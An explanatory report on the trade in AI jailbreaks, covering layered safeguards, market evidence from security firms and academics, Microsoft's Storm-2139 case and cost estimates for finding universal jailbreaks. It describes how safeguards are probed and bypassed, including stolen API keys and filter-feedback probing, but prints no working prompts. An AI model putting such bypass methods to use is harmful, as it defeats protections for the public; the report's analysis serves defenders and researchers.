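# Jailbreak brokerage: the trade in ways around AI safeguards, and how defenders detect and classify probing

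## What is a jailbreak, and what does a broker add?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that keep the model from giving help its provider disallows. The provider is the company that runs the model and offers access to it through a chat window or an interface that other software can call. Some people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity or as paid research, and others because they want the disallowed help.

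Jailbreak brokerage means finding, packaging or passing on jailbreaks for others to use. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. The security industry mostly uses the narrower term "jailbreak-as-a-service", which means selling continuing access to a commercial model that the seller has already jailbroken. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, call this the dominant business model among criminal AI services. Brokerage also includes selling the text of a prompt once or posting it for free as a hobby. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes hacker forums where members trade techniques, alongside underground markets that sell jailbroken models.

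### The safeguards a request meets

Providers seldom rely on one safeguard. They stack several imperfect ones, and a request meets them in roughly the following order.

Access rules determine who may use a model and which version they get. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Identity checks are also part of this layer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses them to make it harder for banned users to open new accounts.

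The next safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Detecting a bad request and choosing how to respond are separate decisions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available classifier for incoming requests, leaves the response to the application's developer, who can allow the request, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or pass it to a human reviewer. When the classifiers on Fable 5 block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. Anthropic also sets these classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through, but it also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests wrongly blocked, such as those from an honest programmer.

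A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may still refuse because developers train models to decline certain kinds of help. Unlike the classifiers, which run separately, this safeguard is part of the model itself. If the model answers, another classifier can check the answer before the user sees it. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, this classifier reads the request and the answer together, so it may catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

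The last layer analyzes conversation logs. It can't stop the first harmful answer, but it can cover weeks of conversations, while the classifiers process one exchange at a time. The hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and then bans the account. A human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also adds any jailbreaks it discovers to the training data for the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

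Stacking safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a stack of seven and found that they did not fail independently. Between 71% and 83% of the overlap, depending on the statistical method, arose because some forbidden behaviours were easier to elicit than others, regardless of the safeguard. Given the same hostile prompts, four of the seven safeguards nearly always returned the answer the model would have given without them. A provider therefore cannot determine how strong the stack is by testing each layer alone.

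### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic considers narrow jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, even when the behaviour is harmful, because an attacker who needs help with ten things has obtained help with only one.

Researchers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for prompting strategies that systematically get past safeguards and so let a user complete a harmful process that needs many exchanges with the model. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is as good as unrestricted access would give. The definition in the UK AI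 Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* requires only that an attack work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. By that standard, the institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

A "universal" jailbreak works across requests to a given model, but it may be useless on another company's model. Some jailbreaks do work across companies. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, recorded two that worked on several companies' services in almost the same form.

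People do not always agree on whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak. In the same month, researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted that the method got past its safeguards but judged that it reached only the safety margin, where the blocked work is mostly routine defence. The Amazon method counts as a minor jailbreak under the definition used here. A prompt can get past a safeguard without producing anything dangerous, so whether something is a jailbreak is better judged separately from how much it matters.

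### Two neighbours: prompt injection and open weights

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The victim is usually the model's own user, whose assistant starts following a stranger's instructions. In a jailbreak, the user is the one working against the safeguards. The terms overlap in practice. Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as one method of reaching it, while a 2024 taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison calls NIST's classification a mistake. The distinction is useful to defenders because evidence of a jailbreak is in the user's own requests, while evidence of an injection is in outside documents.

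The other neighbouring practice is removing refusals from open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute notes that whoever holds the weights can cheaply train the refusals away and switch off any classifier. The developer cannot repair a copy on somebody else's computer. This is not jailbreaking in the sense used here, because there is no hosted safeguard to get past. But it limits what a jailbreak is worth, since a criminal satisfied with a free, downloadable model has no reason to pay for a way into a guarded one. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that such free models were available at the end of 2025 but were weaker than the commercial model behind one criminal service they had examined. Guarded models will remain worth breaking into as long as that gap lasts.

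### What a broker changes

Without a broker, a person who wants harmful help from a guarded model also needs the skill to get past its safeguards. A broker lets someone else supply that skill. Clymer and colleagues include this possibility in their account of risk, noting that people with no harmful purpose may find and share jailbreaks that novices then use. Other criminal markets work the same way. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of a forum trade in tools for disguising malware, cites earlier empirical work showing that ready-made criminal services substantially lower the technical barrier to entry.

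Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute give some sense of the skill involved. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system, but more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for another system released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. The gap reflects both the second system's stronger safeguards and the extra work of inventing a method instead of using a known one. Someone who buys a jailbreak is paying to skip that extra work.

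One discovery can also serve any number of users. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak becoming available to every would-be attacker at once. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because the kind of attack they modeled takes a novice a long time even with help. A faster kind of attack would leave the developer less time. They acknowledge that the model is a toy, but it illustrates that the danger from a shared jailbreak depends on how many people are partway through an attempt when it arrives.

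Secrecy matters more to a finder who wants to sell a jailbreak than to one who wants to use it once, because a fix by the provider ends all later sales. *The AI Data Broker Economy* (Claremont Graduate University, 2025) says sold jailbreaks last days to weeks before providers' fixes make them useless, though it offers no measurements. Reporting a jailbreak to the provider ends its market value immediately, so a finder weighs the sale against whatever the provider offers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) repeats a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher with no well-paid legitimate channel may prefer the black market. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay.

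Selling a jailbreak prompt makes it harder to keep secret, because every customer who learns it can leak or resell it. This is probably one reason sellers offer a service instead of the text. The customer types a request into the seller's page and never sees the jailbreak.

### Finder, packager, seller, user

To illustrate the division of labour, suppose a publisher runs a reading assistant with safeguards against revealing the endings of detective novels.

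Ana, the finder, likes puzzles and doesn't want to spoil the books for anyone. Over a weekend she finds a way of asking that makes the assistant name the culprit in one novel, which is a narrow jailbreak. After many more attempts she has a version that works for every title in the catalogue, which makes it a universal jailbreak in this example.

Ben, the packager, buys it from her and puts it behind a web page with a single box for the book's title. Carla sells subscriptions to the page, advertises it and handles complaints. Dev, the user, wants to spoil a book at his book club's next meeting. He pays Carla, types in the title and reads the ending.

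Dev could not have found the jailbreak, and Ana has never heard of Dev. The publisher's logs now show only requests from Ben's account about one novel after another. When the publisher notices and repairs the weakness, Dev complains to Carla, Carla complains to Ben, and Ben goes back to Ana. She starts testing again to find what the assistant blocks and what it allows. This repeated testing is called boundary probing, and it is the part of the trade that a provider has some chance of detecting early.

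One person can fill several of these roles, and in a small operation may fill the first three. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, finds that the middle of the chain, where access is packaged and sold, shapes the criminal AI market much more than technical novelty does. It also finds that some services are public models repackaged at inflated prices, so a seller may not have a jailbreak to sell. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a separate trade in which vendors resell access to US models at a discount to developers in mainland China, where those models are restricted or unavailable. These vendors get their customers around an access rule, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

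### How far the comparison with other brokers goes

Cybercrime already has brokers. According to Claremont Graduate University, initial access brokers break into corporate networks and sell the access to ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Exploit brokers trade in working methods of attacking software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed. In both trades, as with jailbreaks, one person supplies the skill and another does the final damage, and the goods lose their value once the defender learns of them.

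A jailbreak is more like a software exploit than like the network access that an access broker sells. The broker sells a way into one company's network, and that company is the victim. A jailbreak works on a service that millions of people share, and the buyer chooses a target afterwards, usually someone outside the service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute draw on the similarity to exploits when they suggest that rewards for reported jailbreaks could help as disclosure does for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

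Jailbreaks differ from software exploits in how they are repaired. A software maker publishes a fix and then waits for thousands of organisations to install it, while attackers keep using the flaw against those that haven't. The provider of a hosted model changes it once for everybody. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had it ready by the end of the same month. This ought to make a jailbreak a worse investment than an exploit.

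But a software flaw is usually a mistake at an identifiable place in the code, and correcting the mistake removes the flaw, while a jailbreak seldom has one clean fix. The same new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and because it was trained against one technique, it is unclear how well it would work against the next. Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that no model is likely ever to be fully robust. People disagree about how slow repair must be. Google has declined to run disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, partly because it says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right if defenders can block known classes quickly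 but new ones keep appearing. A broker's jailbreaks would then soon stop working, but the supplier could usually find more.

### Is brokerage a threat class of its own?

Treating incidents as one threat class makes sense when they share an actor, an aim, a method and a point of defence. If they share less, a common name may hide differences that a defender needs to see.

Brokerage meets this test unevenly. The actors range from hobbyists to organised sellers, and their aims vary from money to recognition. The commercial trade is more uniform, because suppliers earn money from other people's use of a jailbreak and so want it to keep working. The method is nearly always the same, since somebody has to test a hosted model's safeguards repeatedly before there is a jailbreak to pass on. The point of defence is also shared, because both the testing and the later use run through the provider's own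 systems and leave records there.

The case for a separate class therefore rests mostly on method and on where defenders can act. The distinction also matters in practice. A provider that mistakes Ben's account for a lone user's will ban it and investigate no further, while Ben opens another account and keeps serving Carla's customers with the same jailbreak. Fixing the weakness Ana found, or detecting her while she is still testing, affects everyone further down the chain.

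## Who trades in jailbreaks, and how good is the evidence?

Most of what is known about the jailbreak trade comes from security companies that monitor criminal forums and chat channels. They have found many people offering or seeking jailbreaks but have documented far fewer sales, and they seldom test whether an advertised jailbreak works. University researchers who studied large archives of similar material describe a more modest trade.

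### Free sharing, joint work and sale

Much of the exchange is free. In 2023 thousands of people were already swapping jailbreak prompts in Reddit and Discord groups, and by 2025 one Reddit forum on the subject had about 141,000 members, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025). Joining takes one click, so that figure reflects curiosity at least as much as criminal intent. Much of what circulates is also poor. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens draws on forums, code-sharing sites and private chats that the security company Bitsight followed from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens calls the early prompts noisy, unverified and often useless, and found some from 2023 still circulating.

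Open Measures, a threat-intelligence service that follows fringe online communities, has described how jailbreakers use different platforms for different parts of the work. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover jailbreaking on the anonymous message board 4chan, groups on Discord develop methods together, and sellers look for buyers on a messaging app. Promotion happens on X, though Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, told IT Brew that this was "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". IT Brew gives no count of posts, sellers or sales, so the study is better evidence of how people arrange the work than of how much of it there is. The people developing methods on one platform also may not be supplying the sellers on another.

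In a January 2026 review for Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho named jailbreak-as-a-service as the dominant business model. They followed the brands sold in underground forums and examined one service in depth. Its operator charged $300 a month for what was supposedly an uncensored model running on the operator's own machines. Their analysis strongly suggested that the service was instead passing customers' requests to one or more mainstream models through channels that hid the source. Google, whose models the service appears to have used, reached the same conclusion.

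Ciancaglini and Sancho saw no criminal group running a model it had built itself. They also found that new brands had stopped appearing every week and a few had lasted. Their technical work is good evidence of how these services operate, but weaker evidence that a few brands dominate the market, because they discuss a handful of well-known brands and give no figure for their market share.

### What the companies counted

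Group-IB, another security company, searched dark-web forums for posts offering or requesting jailbreaks. By the end of September 2025 it had recorded 251, nearly twice as many as in all of 2024. If all 251 date from the first nine months of 2025, that is about 28 a month, up from about 11 a month in 2024. Posting has evidently increased, but the count includes both buyers and sellers, and a seller who advertises one product in several places may be counted more than once.

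Group-IB also found criminal chatbots on sale for $30 to $200 a month, with a little over 1,000 users in total. At those prices, a thousand subscribers would bring in a combined $30,000 to $200,000 a month for the sellers, before costs. If that is anywhere near the size of the whole subscription market, the market is small.

*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, draws on a broader sample of more than 7,400 posts mentioning AI models or tools, collected from underground forums and messaging channels. More than 77% were about ways around the restrictions on public models, and another 22% were about uncensored models. These percentages weight all posts equally, so a beginner's question counts as much as an offer of sale. Discussion of jailbreaks jumped in December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to several major model releases in November and December.

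ZeroFox's *Flash Report* (2026) documents the same reaction as it happened. Within a week of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, ZeroFox researchers had found people on the dark web discussing alleged jailbreaks of the models. ZeroFox warns that it cannot always verify its information independently, and swindlers can use a new model's release to advertise as easily as anyone else can.

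The largest number by far comes from Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which counts more than 22 million posts discussing or advertising AI for criminal purposes in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint ran automated language analysis over forums and closed chat channels to get this figure. It covers every criminal use of AI, including tools for beating identity checks, and Flashpoint reports heavy spamming by sellers. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* records a rise of about 97% in mentions in a single month, October 2026. So fast a rise probably reflects news coverage more than changes in the trade. The gap between 251 and 22 million comes mostly from what each company chose to count, and neither counted sales.

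### Why an advert is weak evidence

All these companies sell protection against the activity they are counting. Group-IB's figures appear on a page that offers its testing service. Flashpoint follows its findings with advice to obtain intelligence from closed criminal channels, which is what it sells. The counts may still be accurate, but companies have little reason to publicize a quiet year, and this affects which findings reach the public. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that security vendors in general have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon".

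The adverts are also unreliable evidence. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes many minor brands, many of them scams that last about a month, and sellers who relaunch under a new name after a service fails. Analysts can therefore count one seller as several services. Ciancaglini and Sancho found a site using the name of a famous criminal brand, whose operators claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the researchers treat with suspicion. Sellers can also profit from fake jailbreaks, since a customer may buy one before discovering the fraud and can't easily go to the police.

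BI.ZONE is one of the few companies to test the products in this trade. Its analysts could not get a ready-to-use attack tool out of any of the popular uncensored models they tried. The best scripts had a sound structure with broken parts, and the worst did not run at all. Code from jailbroken public models mostly contained errors too. A skilled programmer could assemble something that worked from the fragments, so the models mainly helped people who least needed help. These results concern malicious code and the models of early 2026. They are little evidence about fraud, since scam emails don't need working code.

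### What academic researchers found

In 2023, Lin and other researchers carried out the first systematic academic study of paid criminal AI services. They examined 212 services, which they called "Malla", for malicious applications of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to Hughes and colleagues, Lin's team gained access to the services and used them to produce malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. The team identified only eight models behind the 212 services. The study is now dated because models and safeguards have changed a great deal, but two years later Trend Micro described the same pattern of many brands running on few models.

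Hughes and colleagues have since done a much larger study. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words connected with AI, and kept 97,895 discussion threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025. They later extended the collection to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. They used software to group the threads by topic, then read about 3,200 of them closely. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

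Until late 2024, developers advertised new "Dark AI" services, meaning chatbots jailbroken or supposedly retrained for crime, on most of the major forums. Forum members often asked for free access, but the researchers hardly ever found anyone discussing whether the services were useful. They conclude that others have overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack, partly because newcomers to these forums want the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

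The volumes were also small. Through 2025, no AI-related topic, including the one covering jailbreaks, had more than 100 new threads in a month. These are undercounts, because the software left many threads without a topic, including 43.7% of those in a check of boards known to be about AI. Even if the counts were doubled, the subject would still be minor.

Silence on a forum is ambiguous, though, because a customer whose purchase works has little reason to announce it. The study also deliberately leaves out organised crime groups and states. A smaller study of 160 threads does support Hughes and colleagues. It found that forum members mostly tried to jailbreak or adopt mainstream tools and had very little success with custom criminal ones.

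*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found that users of a dark-web fraud forum rarely mentioned AI. The researchers searched the forum for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of ordinary and criminal chatbots and terms for jailbreaking. Only 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments contained any of them. This is compatible with BI.ZONE's 77%, because BI.ZONE measured the share of jailbreak posts among posts that already mentioned AI, while the fraud study measured mentions of AI across the whole forum.

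Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than 2 million real conversations, some from dedicated jailbreaking communities and some from general-purpose chatbots. Jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than other conversations by measures such as variety of vocabulary and how far the text could be compressed. This fits poorly with the vendors' claim that jailbreaks are growing steadily more sophisticated, though professionals' best work may never appear in such a dataset.

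### Storm-2139

Microsoft's statements and its civil complaint against a group it calls Storm-2139 describe one operation from end to end. These are one party's allegations, though unusually specific.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that its customers' API keys were being used to generate images its rules forbid. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a paid online service. A group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It had also written an image-making program that people could use without writing code, and set up a relay that sent their requests to Microsoft's service under the stolen keys. The customers who owned the keys paid for the use. Microsoft says the scheme produced thousands of harmful images and would have continued past September 2024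 if it had not cancelled and replaced the keys.

The group's software also reported whether Microsoft's filters had rejected a request. Microsoft alleges that this feedback, together with the stolen access, let the group work out ways around the filters. The group had thus built boundary probing into its product, so a customer's rejected request could be as informative to the suppliers as their own tests.

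In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to their operation. Masada, a lawyer for Microsoft, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that one purpose of the seizure was to find out how the group made money. Members began to blame one another, some apparently in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

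Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, providers and users. The creators developed the tools, which was Ana's work and part of Ben's. The providers, like Ben and Carla, modified the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. The users, like Dev, typed in what they wanted. In the complaint, Microsoft's lawyers call both creators and providers "infrastructure providers", which suggests that the two roles are hard to separate in practice.

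Ben used his own accounts for the book-spoiling business, whereas these providers sold stolen access along with the way around the filters. A customer might have wanted the forbidden images or just free use of an expensive service. Of the seven end users in the complaint, four made harmful content, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three gained access but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but they are a reason not to assume that every customer of such a service is buying a jailbreak.

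The size of the operation is unclear. In one message to Microsoft's lawyers, an interested party alleged that a relay had more than 3,500 users, but this is an accusation rather than a count. Neither the statements nor the complaint gives a figure for the group's earnings.

### Who wants the disallowed help

Sexual content accounts for a good part of the demand, and not only in the Storm-2139 case. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied uncensored models that anyone can download, and found that people on three underground forums used them mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Hughes and colleagues found that fraudsters mostly used ordinary commercial products, in trades that already relied on automation, such as fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Much of that work needs no jailbreak, because ordinary models will write a polite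 email in good English.

Ciancaglini and Sancho discuss an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a group with suspected ties to China used the company's Claude models to prepare attacks on governments and critical infrastructure. The case is not evidence of a market in jailbreaks, since a group with state funding can presumably do its own jailbreaking. Ciancaglini and Sancho caution against assuming that ordinary criminals have the same needs or skills.

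The evidence on extremists is more about sharing jailbreaks than buying them. ICCT (2024), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, studied how far-right users exploited AI tools to spread hateful content, and covered jailbreaking. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, recorded "sovereign citizens", who believe the state's laws don't apply to them, sharing prompts, working out together how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and splitting the cost of subscriptions. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, raises the graver possibility that advanced models will supply the expertise that people who want to commit mass murder have usually lacked. This is a reason to worry about what a broker could sell to a terrorist, but it isn't evidence that a broker has done so.

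### Could buyers use open-weight models instead?

Jailbreak brokers' strongest competitor may be uncensored models that anyone can download for free. Lin and colleagues estimated how many were available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Testing every model would have taken too long, so they started from 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and traced which others derived from these or had learned from the same harmful datasets. Of the 17,104 models they mapped, they classified 11,598 as uncensored. They then tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all 84 were uncensored.

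Twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each. The supply is clearly enormous, but downloads don't measure criminal demand, since the most popular model, with over 19 million, is a general-purpose one that its developer released without moderation. On the three underground forums, only 32 of 16,106 listings involved such models, which is about what one would expect of a free product. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the paid criminal chatbots. Open models that do come with refusals also offer little resistance. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, said they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

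Flashpoint believes criminals are already switching to models they run on their own machines. It saw them do this increasingly in the first half of 2026, with less need to buy access or ask for help. BI.ZONE's figures lend this some support. About 70% of the uncensored products in its sample were retrained open-source models, and about 30% were public models with a jailbreak already installed.

Trend Micro found that jailbroken commercial models dominate, but it focused on services that survive by charging, whereas BI.ZONE included products that people give away. A seller who wants $300 every month needs to offer something the customer can't download.

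Forum posts don't establish how far buyers have switched to open-weight models. More than three-quarters of the posts BI.ZONE examined were about getting around the restrictions on public models, which suggests that most people there still want to use those models. But people who already run a satisfactory model on their own computers have little reason to ask a forum for help, so the posts over-represent those still trying to get around a public model's restrictions. If buyers do move to open-weight models, public discussion of jailbreaks could fall while misuse stays the same or grows.

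How well a free model substitutes for a jailbreak depends on the task. A fraudster who needs fluent messages in six languages can manage with a fairly weak model, so open-weight models should displace jailbreaks at that end of the market first. Jailbreaks also compete there with stolen accounts, which Rapid7 lists with free tools as the usual choice of criminals with little money. A broker's more lasting customers are people whose tasks are too hard for any model they can download, and people who lack the hardware or patience to run one.

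A buyer can also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people behind an operation may use different AI models at different stages. Someone could do most of a job on a free model at home and pay for a jailbreak only where that model fails. The provider of the guarded model would then see a few difficult requests in its logs, but not the earlier ones that might have explained their purpose.

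## How much does it cost to get around current safeguards, and when does resale pay?

The cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely between models. The most detailed public estimate comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that attacked the flagship models of four companies in the summer of 2026 and calculated the cost of each success. It jailbroke two of the models for under $300 each but found no reliable jailbreak for the other two.

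### The AI Security Leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical and openly malicious. The team also collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose the other 500.

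A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the team tried every candidate on a few requests, ran only the promising ones on the full set, and used software to grade the answers. On 600 answers that people also graded, the software missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks, so the totals below are probably too low.

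| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The expert's candidates succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

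The $58 and $278 are the team's bill for using each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The team found none for the two stronger models, so it calculated a lower bound. The true success rate could still be slightly above zero when no candidate works, so the team priced the search as if about three candidates had worked, roughly the highest expected number that could plausibly yield none by chance. If a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, the team is 95% confident that finding it would cost at least $14,200. A longer search with no successes would have produced a higher bound, so the figure partly reflects the size of the experiment.

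FAR.AI's full results don't support the claim in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every domain. A jailbreak counted if it worked in only one domain, and the domain-by-domain estimates include no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

Safeguards may have held in biology because the providers blocked most harmful requests there before the model produced anything. When the team sent the harmful requests with no jailbreak, the providers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of those about biology at this stage, but none of those about cyberattacks. Early blocking can't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held in chemistry with almost none of it. But the results suggest that both of the weaker providers already had a useful safeguard and had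 not extended it to every dangerous subject.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

The estimate covers the price of using the models but excludes labour, including the work of collecting the techniques, writing the software that combined them and building a way to grade the results. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has the techniques and tools, and they present the figures as a comparison between models, since an attacker without the tools would have different costs.

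The figures also depend on how careful the attacker is. For cyberattack help from Grok 4.5, the launch post gives an average of $24. Timm and colleagues put the cost at $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and then checks that the best one is reliable, and at $954 for one who checks every candidate in full. The models rank in the same order under all these assumptions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

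FAR.AI's cost formula also has no term for accounts that a provider closes during the search. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and a criminal running a similar search would risk losing accounts and having to pay for replacements.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is a lower bound for its own search method, because it excludes labour and lost accounts. Adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, could bring the cost below that figure for the strongest models. FAR.AI left them out because running them on this scale would have cost too much, but acknowledges that they can be particularly effective where fixed attacks stop working.

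The UK AI Security Institute did get past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack help in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long autonomous tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable. Unlike a criminal, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI had worked to repair the reported jailbreaks by the launch in July, days before FAR.AI's test, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

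The results were similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's toolkit also found nothing, but Digital Today reports that red-teamers at the institute found a way past the model's safeguards in about six hours. The method worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200.

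OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and on none after repairs. Experts who could see the defences seem to have achieved more in a few hours of work. For a well-defended model, the cost of finding a jailbreak probably depends less on computing power than on the searcher's expertise and how much of the defences they can see.

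### What later success rates measure

Newer models have since replaced several of those that FAR.AI tested. The security company Gray Swan measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported success rates of 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest in November, success rates on 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt.

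These averages combine people of very different ability. In one set of contest figures covering 26 models, Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants, of whom only 1,179 succeeded at least once. Those 1,179 had 157,308 successes, an average of 133 each. Some of the others may have stopped after one try, but the figures are consistent with a trade in which a few skilled finders could supply many customers.

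An average success rate per attempt is a poor guide to how many tries an attacker needs. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, five times each. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once with 28.8% of requests. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of requests. If its tries had been independent, each with a 44.2% chance of success, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests. The successes must therefore cluster on certain requests, while others keep failing when repeated.

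Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. When Cisco tested GPT-5.4 with multi-turn conversations instead of single messages, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, though it fell for some other models.

The success rate per attempt measures how often an attack yields one harmful answer, while the cost per universal jailbreak reflects how hard it is to find a method that keeps working on new requests, which is what a broker needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers try 50 jailbreaks on each of two models, using the same 50 requests, and succeed in 2% of attempts on both. On the first model, each jailbreak works on only one request. On the second, one jailbreak works on all 50 requests and the rest never work. A broker could sell only the one that works on all 50. The 6.2% success rate against Gemini 4 Neon therefore can't show whether a universal jailbreak of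 it would cost more than the $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

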